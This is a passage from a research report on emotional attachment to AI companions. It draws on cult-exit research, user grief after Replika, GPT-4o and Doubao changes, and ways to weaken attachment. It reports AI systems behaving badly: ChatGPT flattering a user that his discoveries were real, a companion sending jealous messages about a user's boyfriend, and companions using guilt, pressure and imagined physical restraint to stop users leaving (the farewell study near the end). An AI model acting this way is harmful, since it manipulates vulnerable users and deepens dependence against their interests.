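Martin's followers had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. One of them, a doctor named Charles Laughead, published the prophecy in a magazine in September and announced a book of her teachings. The psychologists also judged similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, members spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the psychologists treated this as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive at an earlier appointed time, Martin lectured an air force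 sergeant for an hour and a half, and the psychologists presented this as an example of vigorous recruiting.

The researchers also influenced what happened. Members took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failed prophecy, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. Laughead followed and urged him to keep the faith, saying, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and said his doubts were gone. Martin, who had been in tears, only then wrote the message that God had spared the world.

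The excitement soon passed. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting. The group had broken up by the time Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up. None of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends or describes the prophecy.

Kelly's case is strongest on the recruiting and the interference, because the researchers' notes document both. The evidence for what each follower believed afterwards is weaker. Kelly found no record of Laughead recanting, and people can stop talking about a prophecy out of embarrassment while still half believing it. But the book's argument depended on lasting belief, which it did not show. It counted only eight heavily committed people among the 33 who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, yet a year later Festinger wrote that 25 to 30 followers had "believed completely".

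Later studies of other groups also did not find what Festinger predicted. A Pentecostal group did not turn to recruiting when the apocalypse it expected did not happen. Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after failed predictions, and a Baha'i group became smaller and less convinced.

The evidence supports little of the original claim. Some members kept believing for a few days, encouraged by a man they thought the aliens had sent. Martin, Laughead and his wife continued to believe in messages from space and to study them together. Some followers gave Martin money to live on after she fled the area, though an observer noted that they were not contributing to the sect's cause. The failure seems to have ended belief in the prediction fairly quickly, while some wider beliefs and personal loyalties survived. This is a modest case of belief perseverance, and it gives little reason to fear that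 contradicting users will strengthen their beliefs. Festinger's general theory also rests on laboratory experiments, which Kelly's findings do not affect.

### Most recruits leave without help

In the 1970s, many parents feared that groups such as the Unification Church could brainwash recruits so thoroughly that they would never leave on their own. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested this by following more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend the church's residential workshops around London in 1979. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* that 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years.

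Sexton's *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (1984), a review of her 1984 book, reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. So about six in ten of those who joined had left or reduced their commitment by then. James Beckford, another British sociologist, found that about three quarters of British recruits left within a year.

Barker's figures are unusually good for this field because she started with people who came to the workshops, rather than former members who volunteered to talk. They show that most people could resist the church's methods. They are less informative about the minority who stayed, and defenders of the brainwashing theory argue that a group's power should be judged by its effect on the people it keeps. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may have more in common with the 4% than with the typical recruit.

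High turnover also makes the effect of reminders harder to measure. In the year-long Character.AI survey, about a quarter of those who answered again had stopped using chatbots. A state that introduced reminders and counted only how many users quit would credit the reminders with many departures that would have happened anyway.

### Personal ties on the way in and out

Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge argued in *Networks of Faith* (1980) that people usually join religious groups through personal ties, and often befriend members before they accept the group's beliefs. In their data on Mormon missionaries, calling on strangers led to about one conversion in a thousand attempts, but about half of the people who met missionaries in the home of a Mormon friend or relative converted. People who accept such an invitation are probably interested already, so friendship does not explain the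 whole difference.

People can also become attached to a chatbot before they believe it is conscious. Correcting that belief then leaves the attachment in place, and the attachment may bring the belief back.

Social ties also matter when people leave cults. Stuart Wright, an American sociologist, studied 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishnas or the Children of God, 15 from each. *Leaving Cults* (1991), a review of his book of the same name, reports that he compared them with 45 current members, using a questionnaire and interviews of one to two hours.

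Some members began to leave when contact with the outside world broke their isolation. Others formed a close relationship with one person that competed with their commitment to the group. Members also became disillusioned when the group failed to transform the world as it had promised, or did not live up to its own ideals.

These departures give some support to the idea that learning something can loosen a bond, since the members left after learning of broken promises and hypocrisy. But those were ways the group had let them down. A user who has always known that a companion is not human learns of no such failure from a notice saying so.

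Beckford's interviews with 26 former Unification Church members give even less support to the idea that beliefs must change before people leave. By his account, members generally left because they were exhausted and poorly fed, or because they resented rigid leaders who lived better than ordinary members, not because their beliefs had changed. Most had long had doubts but usually suppressed them. They often made the final decision suddenly, after a chance conversation or a bout of homesickness.

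Both studies depend on participants' memories, and Barker notes that accounts of joining and leaving become more selective over time. Wright found his interviewees through posters and newspaper advertisements at universities in the northeastern United States, so they may not be typical. Still, the two studies suggest that doubt alone often fails to make people leave, and that a change in their daily lives or relationships can matter more.

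Wright compared leaving a cult to divorce. Many of Wright's interviewees remained fond of parts of their old life, especially their close friendships with other members. Two thirds said they were "wiser for the experience", while 9% felt duped or brainwashed and 7% felt angry.

Even leaving voluntarily could be painful. Beckford's interviewees described confusion, shame, guilt and listlessness that often lasted six months or longer. In a follow-up of 66 people who had left the Unification Church, 36% reported serious emotional problems afterwards, and two had been in hospital. Clinicians often blame such problems on how the group treated its members, whereas sociologists who have interviewed former members tend to attribute them to grief at losing friends. Both may be right, since all of a person's friends may belong to the group that harmed them.

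### Deprogramming and exit counselling

From the early 1970s, some parents paid deprogrammers to abduct their children, many of them adults, and hold them until they renounced their group. Deprogrammers disputed the group's teachings and gave members information they had not heard. They also tried to build a personal relationship with members and reconnect them with their earlier lives. *Deprogramming The New Exorcism*, a critical account, says deprogrammers assumed that deception, hypnosis, drugs or deprivation had produced the conversion.

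Exit counselling developed out of deprogramming as practitioners gained experience and worried about lawsuits. Counsellors still discuss the group and its methods, but the member takes part voluntarily. According to *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming*, forcible removals have almost disappeared in North America since the early 1990s. The difference between exit counselling and deprogramming was not always clear, because some counsellors met members in remote cabins that were very hard to leave.

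Killaloe Diocese's *Cults How to Help Someone To Leave* (2025) describes two exit counsellors who may spend months or years on a case. They begin with an assessment that takes a day to a week and costs $2,500, then charge $250 an hour. They teach the family about the group, advise them on what to say, and usually work by strengthening relationships the member already has.

The most detailed figures on forcible deprogramming come from a questionnaire that the American Family Foundation, an organisation concerned about cults, printed in its newspaper in 1982. An estimated 1,500 parents of cult members received the newspaper, and 94 replied. They reported 62 forcible deprogrammings, after which 39 people left their group and 23 returned to it. Six of the 23 later left voluntarily.

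| Way out | Where the figure comes from | Cases | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving without intervention | Barker's workshop study | About 100 people who joined | About 60% no longer full-time members after two years |
| Forcible deprogramming | Parents' questionnaire | 62 | 63% left immediately |
| Deprogramming | Informal count in Montreal | 23 | 65% did not return |
| Deprogramming and exit counselling combined | Small study from 1984 | 15 | 67% successful |
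| Deprogramming | One deprogrammer's own estimate | Not given | 85% successful |
| Exit counselling | One counsellor's own estimate | Not given | 75–80% successful |

These figures cannot show which method works best, because nobody compared similar members who received different kinds of help. The parents who answered the questionnaire were readers of a newspaper about cults, and families involved in lawsuits seem to have been especially likely to reply. Practitioners have a reason to overestimate their own success. Hardly any figures cover voluntary exit counselling separately.

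The parents' success rate of 63% is close to the 60% of Barker's recruits who left or cut back without intervention. Deprogramming may still have had an effect, because it took eight and a half days on average, while Barker's recruits had two years to leave, and families may have turned to deprogrammers for more committed members. But some of the people it apparently freed would probably have left later anyway, and others may already have been wavering.

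Whether people left a cult seems to have depended on more than argument. In *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* (1979), Ungerleider and Wellisch interviewed and tested 50 current and former cult members who had contacted them about deprogramming. They compared people who had left after deprogramming, people who had gone back to their cult, people who had left without deprogramming and members who feared it. The four groups differed in how long they had belonged, how much they resisted deprogramming and the state of their parents' marriages.

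Forcible deprogramming could do serious harm. Barker reports that members often returned to their group more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. There were allegations of violence and rape. In 1987 a court convicted a committee member of FAIR, a British anti-cult group, of kidnapping and injuring a 32-year-old Scientologist. Only seven of the 54 parents who answered a question about harm thought deprogramming had done more damage than staying in the group would have, but the survey did not include their children.

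Exit counselling avoids abduction, but it can be expensive, and relatives may spend months trying to influence someone who does not know that a counsellor is advising the family. Nobody seems to have measured how often this causes harm.

### How the way out colours the story

Former members describe their groups differently depending on how they left. Barker reports that researchers have repeatedly found that people who left on their own condemn their groups considerably less than people who were deprogrammed. One of those researchers, Trudy Solomon, observed in 1981 that most of the "atrocity tales" about cults came from deprogrammed members. James Lewis suggested in 1986 that former members' reports of mind control and psychological damage partly reflected what they had learned during deprogramming. Richardson, in *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About New Religious Movements*, adds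 that parents, therapists and leaders of competing religions had a stake in the brainwashing explanation.

The difference could also have other causes. Parents may have been more likely to hire deprogrammers when a group was especially harmful, in which case their children's harsher accounts may be accurate. People who left voluntarily may want to believe that joining was their own choice and not a complete waste of time.

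Former companion users' accounts have the same problem. Members of the Human Line Project's support group, for example, may have learned from each other how to explain what happened to them. After a debunking, a user might say that the companion was only a program and that the company manipulated them. This would show that the user had accepted a new explanation, but not that they had stopped missing the companion. Researchers would have to ask about that separately and check whether the user went back to the companion.

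### How far companion users resemble cult members

Most companion users have no leader to obey, no group to live with and no doctrine to learn. Online communities provide some of this. On the Reddit forum for people with AI partners, users can meet others who share their experience, and a ban on discussing AI sentience keeps out one possible challenge to their beliefs. But someone can become deeply attached to a companion without joining any community.

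A Unification Church member who lost faith in Moon might still love friends in the church, and those friends might encourage the member to stay. A companion user is attached to the companion itself and has no separate circle of fellow believers to leave. The companion provides the affection and, for some users, the evidence that the affection is real.

Martin regained her confidence after the failed prophecy when Brother Henry, whom she trusted, told her that he no longer had doubts. A companion can reassure a doubting user in much the same way, at any hour, as ChatGPT did when Allan Brooks asked whether his discoveries were real. But a companion's declaration of love, unlike Martin's prophecy, has no date on which it can fail, so a user may never face an equally clear disappointment.

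Evidence of hypocrisy may also have less effect on companion users than on cult members. Members who saw that their group did not live up to its ideals could blame the whole group, but a user who learns that a company designed the product to keep people talking can blame the company and feel sorry for the companion. One user in the chat-log study already saw the company as the companion's captor.

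The groups Wright studied expected members to put communal life before a private relationship with one person, so a member who fell in love might have to choose between them. Outside relationships probably matter to companion users, but they do not force that choice, because someone can marry and still keep a companion. Research with companion users needs to test whether new relationships weaken the attachment.

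The success rates of deprogramming and exit counselling do not apply to reminders that a companion is artificial. Deprogrammers kept people away from their group for days while arguing with them, and exit counsellors may work with a family for months. A reminder takes a few seconds to read, and the companion is still available afterwards. Going back is also much easier for a companion user, who only has to open an app, than for a former cult member, who has to face the people they left.

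Beckford's finding about doubt is more likely to apply to companion users, because it does not depend on a leader or a doctrine. His interviewees had doubted for a long time before they left, and many companion users already know that their companion is artificial. Reminding them every three hours is unlikely to make them leave if nothing else in their lives changes.

Wright's finding that people can leave a group and remain fond of it probably applies to AI companions too. If so, a user might stop relying on a companion but still remember it with affection. That would satisfy lawmakers who want to reduce heavy use, even though reminding the user that the companion is artificial had not removed the user's feelings.

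## What happens when a companion is changed or withdrawn

Telling users that a companion is artificial doesn't change the companion itself. But companies have also altered companions or shut them down, usually without changing what users believed about them. Researchers call any event that breaks up an existing bond in this way a discontinuation. Discontinuations have caused great distress, even among users who knew they were talking to software. Users lose access to the companion but often remain attached to it, at least for the first few weeks.

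### Two updates and the posts that followed

In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, which had let users have sexual conversations with their companions. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, but the change also affected adult subscribers in other countries, some of whom experienced it as a romantic rejection. Fortune (2024) instead attributes the change to users' complaints about companions flirting with them.

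In August 2025 OpenAI moved ChatGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and flattered users less. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but many people confide in such chatbots. Boles cites a poll in which 27% of Americans used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection.

De Freitas and colleagues treated the two updates as natural experiments. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums for Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each update. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and noted whether it expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

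| Measure | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Sadness and anger about loss also became more common. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

The mental health figures cover only posts that already expressed a loss, so they do not mean that a fifth of Replika users became depressed. The researchers looked for terms such as "depressed", "suicide" and "can't cope", and no clinician assessed anyone, so it is unclear whether someone who wrote "can't cope" was in danger or exaggerating.

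People who post on Reddit are also likely to be heavier users than most. An upset user has more reason to post than a contented one, so negative posts could nearly triple without the number of unhappy users rising as much. De Freitas expects these users to react more strongly than the average person. He told Boles that nobody knows how much of the effect comes from differences between people, such as some having fewer friends offline.

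The larger reaction among Replika users fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. But OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, whereas Replika's change came suddenly and removed something specific that subscribers valued. Either difference could explain part of the larger reaction.

### Mourning and disappointment

Angry posts after an update might come from customers who have simply lost a product they liked. De Freitas and colleagues tested this by asking Replika users how they would feel about losing their companion, a pet, or other favourites such as an app, brand, voice assistant, video game character or car.

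De Freitas reports that users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology, and only the loss of a beloved pet ranked higher. However, they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion than by the other losses. This suggests that they saw it as a different kind of loss from losing a good product.

The ratings were predictions, and people can misjudge how they will feel. The Reddit posts are better evidence in this respect because they followed real losses. For both products, signs of poor mental health and longing for the chatbot as it used to be were more common in posts by people who described it as someone they were attached to.

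That longing is a form of separation distress, which participants in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues showed more mildly after a month. It is also a sign that the attachment is still there, because a user who had stopped caring about the companion would have no reason to want it back.

### The closure of Soulmate

Soulmate, a companion app, closed in September 2023. According to Futurism, it had only a few thousand active users by then, many of whom had left Replika after it removed erotic roleplay. Some of those users stayed with Soulmate even after Replika restored the feature. They lost one companion, formed a bond with another, and lost that one too within about seven months.

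Banks (2024) asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the app shut down. Most found the loss emotionally complex and described it as a literal or metaphorical death.

When a companion was changed or withdrawn, a few people were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught, according to a Syracuse University podcast summary. One user, quoted in Syracuse University's *The Rise of AI Companionship*, wrote, "She is dead along with the family we created".

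In Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, Banks said the users knew the chatbot was not a real person, and paraphrased them as saying, "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". One man, Mike, told her he felt he was losing the love of his life, a chatbot called Anne.

These users already accepted what New York's notice would have told them, and they grieved anyway. So their grief did not depend on thinking the companion was human. It might still have depended on thinking the companion was conscious or loved them.

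Most users coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform, and they often planned this with the companion. Some moved to apps such as Paradot and Chai. Futurism describes a user called Coyote who asked her companion, Allur, whether she should recreate it elsewhere. Allur advised her not to, and she held her own mourning ritual the day before the app closed.

Banks's participants volunteered through an online forum, so the sample probably leaves out people who deleted the app without much concern. The study also ended too soon to show whether any users were satisfied with the recreated companions.

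### Losing GPT-4o twice

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it cut off most users' access to GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, writing petitions and describing what the model had meant to them. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes an analysis of 1,482 posts from this campaign, which found that users grieved for the model much as people grieve for a dead friend.

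OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users. In January 2026 it announced it would retire the model for good on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day, which gave users about two weeks' notice. The Guardian reported that many were in mourning as the date approached. They could copy a companion's memories and quirks to other models, such as Anthropic's Claude, but they said nothing compared to GPT-4o.

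Two weeks' notice let people say goodbye, which Replika's users could not do in 2023, but it evidently did not prevent grief. Nobody seems to have compared people who had notice with people who had none, so it is unknown whether notice made the grief shorter or easier to bear.

One user in the Reddit community for people with AI partners, quoted by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, was grieving because their companion was "nothing like themselves on GPT-5". Another wrote that GPT-5 had told them it was not the same companion.

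Unlike a reminder that the companion is artificial, this disclosure told these users something new. It concerned whether their partner of the past year still existed, which seems to have mattered much more to them than whether the partner had ever been human.

### Withdrawals meant to protect users

Some companies have removed companions for safety reasons. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters, after a 14-year-old who had used the app for months died by suicide. *"Death" of a Chatbot*, a study from the MIT Media Lab, calls the ban a much-needed step but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". These few posts cannot show how most teenagers reacted to the ban, or whether they were better off a few months later.

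China went further in 2026 by banning services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", in the same rules that require a pop-up for excessively dependent users. On 15 July, the day the rules took effect, Alibaba and ByteDance dropped the companion features from Qwen and Doubao, two of the country's largest chatbots, as Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reports. Alibaba removed Qwen's companions immediately, while ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to move theirs to a sister app, Maoxiang, before permanently deleting them. An OECD incident record, *Chinese AI Companions Shut Down, Users Experience Emotional Distress* (2026), reports that Tencent also shut down such services.

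Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate in Kunming, once talked for more than five hours a day to a Doubao companion based on Scaramouche, a video game character. She credited it with pulling her out of self-doubt. On their last day together, she told it, "No matter what, I will find you again." After the shutdown, she created similar characters on other platforms, but each one disappointed her. She kept scrolling through screenshots of their conversations and used text-to-speech software to preserve its voice.

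Another user, Chen, had modelled her companion on an ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. The chats had become an addiction and made her cling to the past, the kind of dependence the rules were meant to prevent. But when the companion disappeared, she joined a campaign for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another version on a different platform. It never felt the same, and she said she would gladly pay Doubao to bring back the original.

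A third user, Tang, more or less gave up the habit after the shutdown. She tried Maoxiang, but disliked the advertisements and found that its characters easily broke out of their roles. She was upset too, and joined other users in protesting online. But she had used the Doubao feature mainly as a creative tool, to act out scenes with characters from her own stories, and had less reason than Li or Chen to search for one particular character.

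A journalist chose these users because they had something to say about the shutdown, so their accounts do not show how many of Doubao's users moved on without much trouble, or how many spent more time with other people afterwards. Chen's case does show that someone who depends heavily on a companion can still want it after the company removes it.

Li's and Chen's disappointment with copies also suggests that they had formed an affectional bond, which Khan and Blagrove define as specific to one partner. Any good chatbot should have satisfied them if they had wanted only a sympathetic listener, but both women seem to have wanted a particular companion. The copies may also have disappointed them because they were worse chatbots, so a better test would be to give users an identical companion under a new name.

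More people may lose a companion for commercial reasons. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer came forward.

Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, reported on 3 December that a little-known company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had agreed to buy Character.AI. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI promises that existing users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but it excludes the accounts of users under 18 from the transfer. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

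### Why some users keep trying to get a companion back

The MIT researchers wanted to know why people respond so differently to similar events. They collected 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums about chatbots and AI relationships, not counting deleted or empty ones. They used a language model to pick out 86,551 that seemed to discuss a discontinuation, then read about 800 themselves, stopping when new posts added nothing to the patterns they had found.

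The larger number counts posts the model selected, not lost companions. When the researchers checked the model on 500 posts they had labelled themselves, it selected 68, 27 of them wrongly. They discarded irrelevant posts as they read, so these errors affect the size of the pool more than the findings.

Many users thought of their companion as separate from the model and the company running it. One, whose companion had begun on ChatGPT, said "now he's running in Kindroid", a companion app. When the companion's behaviour changed, these users tended to blame the company and assume the companion was still intact underneath. One described a companion as "trapped behind the Safety Layer". These users asked each other how to get around the restrictions, which they saw as obstacles rather than protection.

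Users who thought the change was reversible often kept trying to fix it. One repeatedly loaded saved conversations, letters and memories into a chatbot to bring the companion back. The user struggled with knowing that "it isn't real" and that the companion would "glitch, and die again", but kept trying, and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain".

The researchers explain these cycles as ambiguous loss, a concept the family therapist Pauline Boss developed for cases in which someone is neither clearly present nor clearly gone. A chatbot that still answers to the same name after an update fits this description well. The hope is sometimes rational, since after users protested, both Replika and OpenAI restored what they had removed.

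Users who considered the loss final were more likely to look back on the relationship, accept that it was over and move on, sometimes to another companion. One user, who had what they called an AI family on GPT-4o, reached this view through an accurate understanding of the technology. They realised that each version was "literally a different neural network", so the family on GPT-5 would not be "the same beings" even with all the old memories. Thinking of the companions as software made the loss look more permanent, but the user still wrote about them as family.

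The way people described the companion also varied with their distress. Those who gave it a name of its own, called it "he" or "she" and described it as a partner or soulmate often wrote of grief and heartbreak, while those who treated it more like a tool were usually just annoyed that the service had got worse. This does not establish that discouraging people from humanising a companion would spare them grief later, because strong attachment could produce both the language and the grief. The researchers also judged language and distress from the same posts, and a heartbroken person is more likely to write "her" than "it".

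### When users end it themselves

Endings users chose brought more closure than endings a company imposed. The MIT researchers found that people who had decided to leave were less likely to seek help or try to get the companion back, and more likely to write about the relationship as finished.

One such user worked with a different, non-romantic AI assistant to draw up strict rules against returning to the chat, sending one last message or looking for a replacement character. The user kept to the rules even when "every part of me wanted to break them", and thought that not facing the problem alone had mattered most. Another user's companion had helped them realise that they were transgender and given them the confidence to come out. This user left, though it hurt, because they wanted to live in the real world instead of hiding in a digital one.

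Choosing the ending may have helped these users because they knew what had happened and who had decided it. But people who manage to leave may already be more ready to do so than those who lose a companion without warning. Someone who deletes an app and reinstalls it the next night is also less likely to write a farewell post. User-chosen endings were less common in the sample, so this finding rests on fewer cases than the finding about fixing. It has still encouraged the researchers to design endings that users can plan.

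A married man with children uninstalled a chat app after noticing that he was spending more and more time in its fictional world, where he played a prince protected by a female knight. He found little closure, at least at first. "I know she was just lines of code," he wrote, but he said that the emotions had been real and that he felt empty and broken.

He already knew the companion was artificial, and he changed his behaviour while his feelings for it were still strong. He said he did so because of his family and the time he was losing. His case does not fit the order on which the reminder laws are based, in which a belief changes first, then a feeling, then behaviour.

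How long these feelings last is unknown. The Reddit study of the two updates stopped after 30 days, Banks questioned people within days of the closure, and most posts in the MIT study capture a single moment. Grief for a person usually eases with time, and attachment to a lost companion may fade the same way once the daily messages stop. To find out, researchers would have to contact the same users a year later and ask whether they still missed the companion, whether they had replaced it, and whom they now turned to when upset.

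## Methods that may weaken an attachment after it has formed

Withdrawing a companion often doesn't end the user's attachment. Other methods aim to weaken the attachment or help users decide when and how to leave. They include building other relationships, changing how the companion behaves, removing pressure to stay, planning the ending, and getting help from a coach or therapist. Most of the evidence is weak because it comes from forum posts, brief chats with unfamiliar chatbots, or tests that score a chatbot's replies rather than users' feelings.

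### Other relationships and activities

According to UBC News, building real-world relationships did the most to reduce dependence among people who had become emotionally attached to chatbots. The claim comes from *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, the University of British Columbia study of Reddit posts, and is based on seven entries, only four of them from attached users.

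Shen and colleagues searched 14 Reddit forums for posts up to April 2025 about addictive chatbot use. They kept 334 posts and comments in which people described having the problem themselves. In 125 of these, the writer was mainly absorbed in role-played stories. In 86, the writer was mainly attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and in 13 the writer could not stop asking it questions. The writer said whether an attempt to recover had helped in only 79 of the posts and comments. The table shows the most common attempts.

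| What people tried | Entries | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the habit, for example by deleting the app | 28 | 13 found it helpful, 15 did not |
| Hobbies, or other outlets such as writing, drawing and gaming | 20 | 18 of 19 role-players found them helpful |
| Making real connections | 7 | All 4 attached users found it helpful, all 3 role-players did not |

If the type of user made no difference, the seven answers about real connections would still split this cleanly about one time in 35. The researchers looked at several strategies and types of user, so a split like this could easily turn up somewhere by chance. They describe the result as exploratory.

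The pattern makes sense because attached users had been getting warmth and company from the chatbot, which friends can also provide. Role-players wanted stories, and seem to have done better with activities that offered them. One role-player advised others to choose hobbies that matched their characters. Someone whose characters were chefs, for example, might take up cooking.

One of the four attached users had moved away, cut themselves off from other people and gone for years without kind human contact. This user deleted the app for good, got back in touch with old friends and made new ones. This is encouraging given how isolated the user was, but they deleted the app and found company at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which helped. People who manage to make friends may also have been closer to recovery already. The users also judged for themselves what was "helpful", which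 does not show that they stopped missing the chatbot.

Deleting the app without replacing it often fails. Shen and colleagues found reports of relapse in 45 of the 197 entries that described symptoms, and two people dreamed about using a chatbot while they were trying to stop. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), teenagers described quitting Character.AI and coming back days or weeks later, and some had uninstalled and reinstalled it many times. About 11% of the posts asked for advice on how to quit. These teenagers already wanted to quit, so they needed something other than a reason to.

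A human relationship does not automatically replace an AI companion either. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. One woman had a boyfriend and a companion at the same time. The companion wrote jealous messages when she mentioned her boyfriend, so she began calling him "my boy best friend" in the chat. She disliked the jealousy but was still in the relationship with the companion at the time of the interview.

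Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which, for some groups, time spent with an AI companion took away from relationships with other people. Such users may find it easier to see friends if they cut down, and seeing friends may in turn make it easier to cut down. The experiment by Shi and colleagues gives this idea some support, since five minutes with a human stranger made people less inclined to choose an AI next time. Researchers could run a longer trial that pays for attached users to join a weekly club or class and compares them with users on a waiting list.

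### Changing how the companion behaves

A company can also make a companion less affectionate, or have it encourage users to see other people. The user then gets fewer of the messages that strengthen the attachment. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, chatbots that were less relationship-seeking caused less separation distress, but each participant's chatbot stayed the same throughout, so the trial does not show what happens when an established companion becomes less affectionate.

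In October 2025, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond differently to "emotional reliance", a change described in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company's definition separates healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Clinicians helped by writing ideal answers and rating replies. In OpenAI's example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The new model responds with thanks, an explanation that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and a question about what makes these conversations feel easier.

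The company measured the change in three ways:

| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that broke the guidelines |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations (507 in the sample) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Automated scoring of over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | 97% of replies met the guidelines, up from 50% |

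OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the automated scores more exactly, as 0.507 and 0.976. The clinicians' figure is the least favorable and probably the most informative, because people outside the company judged the replies. But across the mental health topics OpenAI tested, two clinicians gave a reply the same verdict only 71–77% of the time, so what counts as a good answer to an attached user is partly a matter of opinion.

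All three figures measure what the model writes, not whether users became less attached, saw more of their friends or moved to another app. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. It could have provided much better evidence by following some of these users and reporting whether that share fell after the update.

OpenAI has since made the test harder. A second AI now plays a user who pushes the model over a long conversation, and the score is the share of the model's messages that stay within policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report from August, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.961 for emotional reliance, compared with 0.989 for the model it replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI calls the two largely comparable and found no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users. But in the test,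 about 4 in 100 of the new model's messages broke the policy, up from about 1 in 100 for the old model. A few lapses could matter more than the average suggests in a long conversation with someone hoping for a declaration of love.

The rules are stricter for teenagers. According to the same report, OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18, or to present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) adds that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra handled emotional reliance among teenagers better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

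These changes apply to a general assistant. A company that sells romantic AI companions has less incentive to make them more emotionally distant, and its users have more reason to object. A sudden change can also hurt the people it is meant to help, as it did when users grieved after a colder model replaced GPT-4o.

Chen and Hiniker propose a gentler method, in which the companion matches the user's level of intimacy instead of always trying to raise it. They also suggest that companions stop ending every message with a question, since people in loving relationships leave each other some space. A user who wanted to step back could write less often and less warmly, and the companion would do the same. This method would not help users who want more intimacy than is good for them, because the companion would match that too.

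### Removing obstacles to leaving

Some companions make it harder to leave, even for users who have decided to. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companions write when a user says goodbye. A goodbye is a clear signal to the app that the user is about to leave. On Flourish, a wellness app, 11.5% of conversations included a farewell, and the share could exceed half in the longest conversations on the platforms studied.

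The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

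The average for the five apps other than Flourish was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Companions also implied that they would suffer, pressed for an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In some replies, the companion described physically holding the user back. These tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship. Flourish's result shows that a company can build a companion that doesn't pressure users to stay.

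To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot's reply varied at random, and participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
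| The chatbot exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| The chatbot wants to say one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

Every tactic kept people longer than a plain goodbye. The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, though the increase in average messages was closer to 16-fold. The effect is small in absolute terms, since even the best tactic kept people less than 90 seconds longer, but a user of a real app might face the same tactic every evening.

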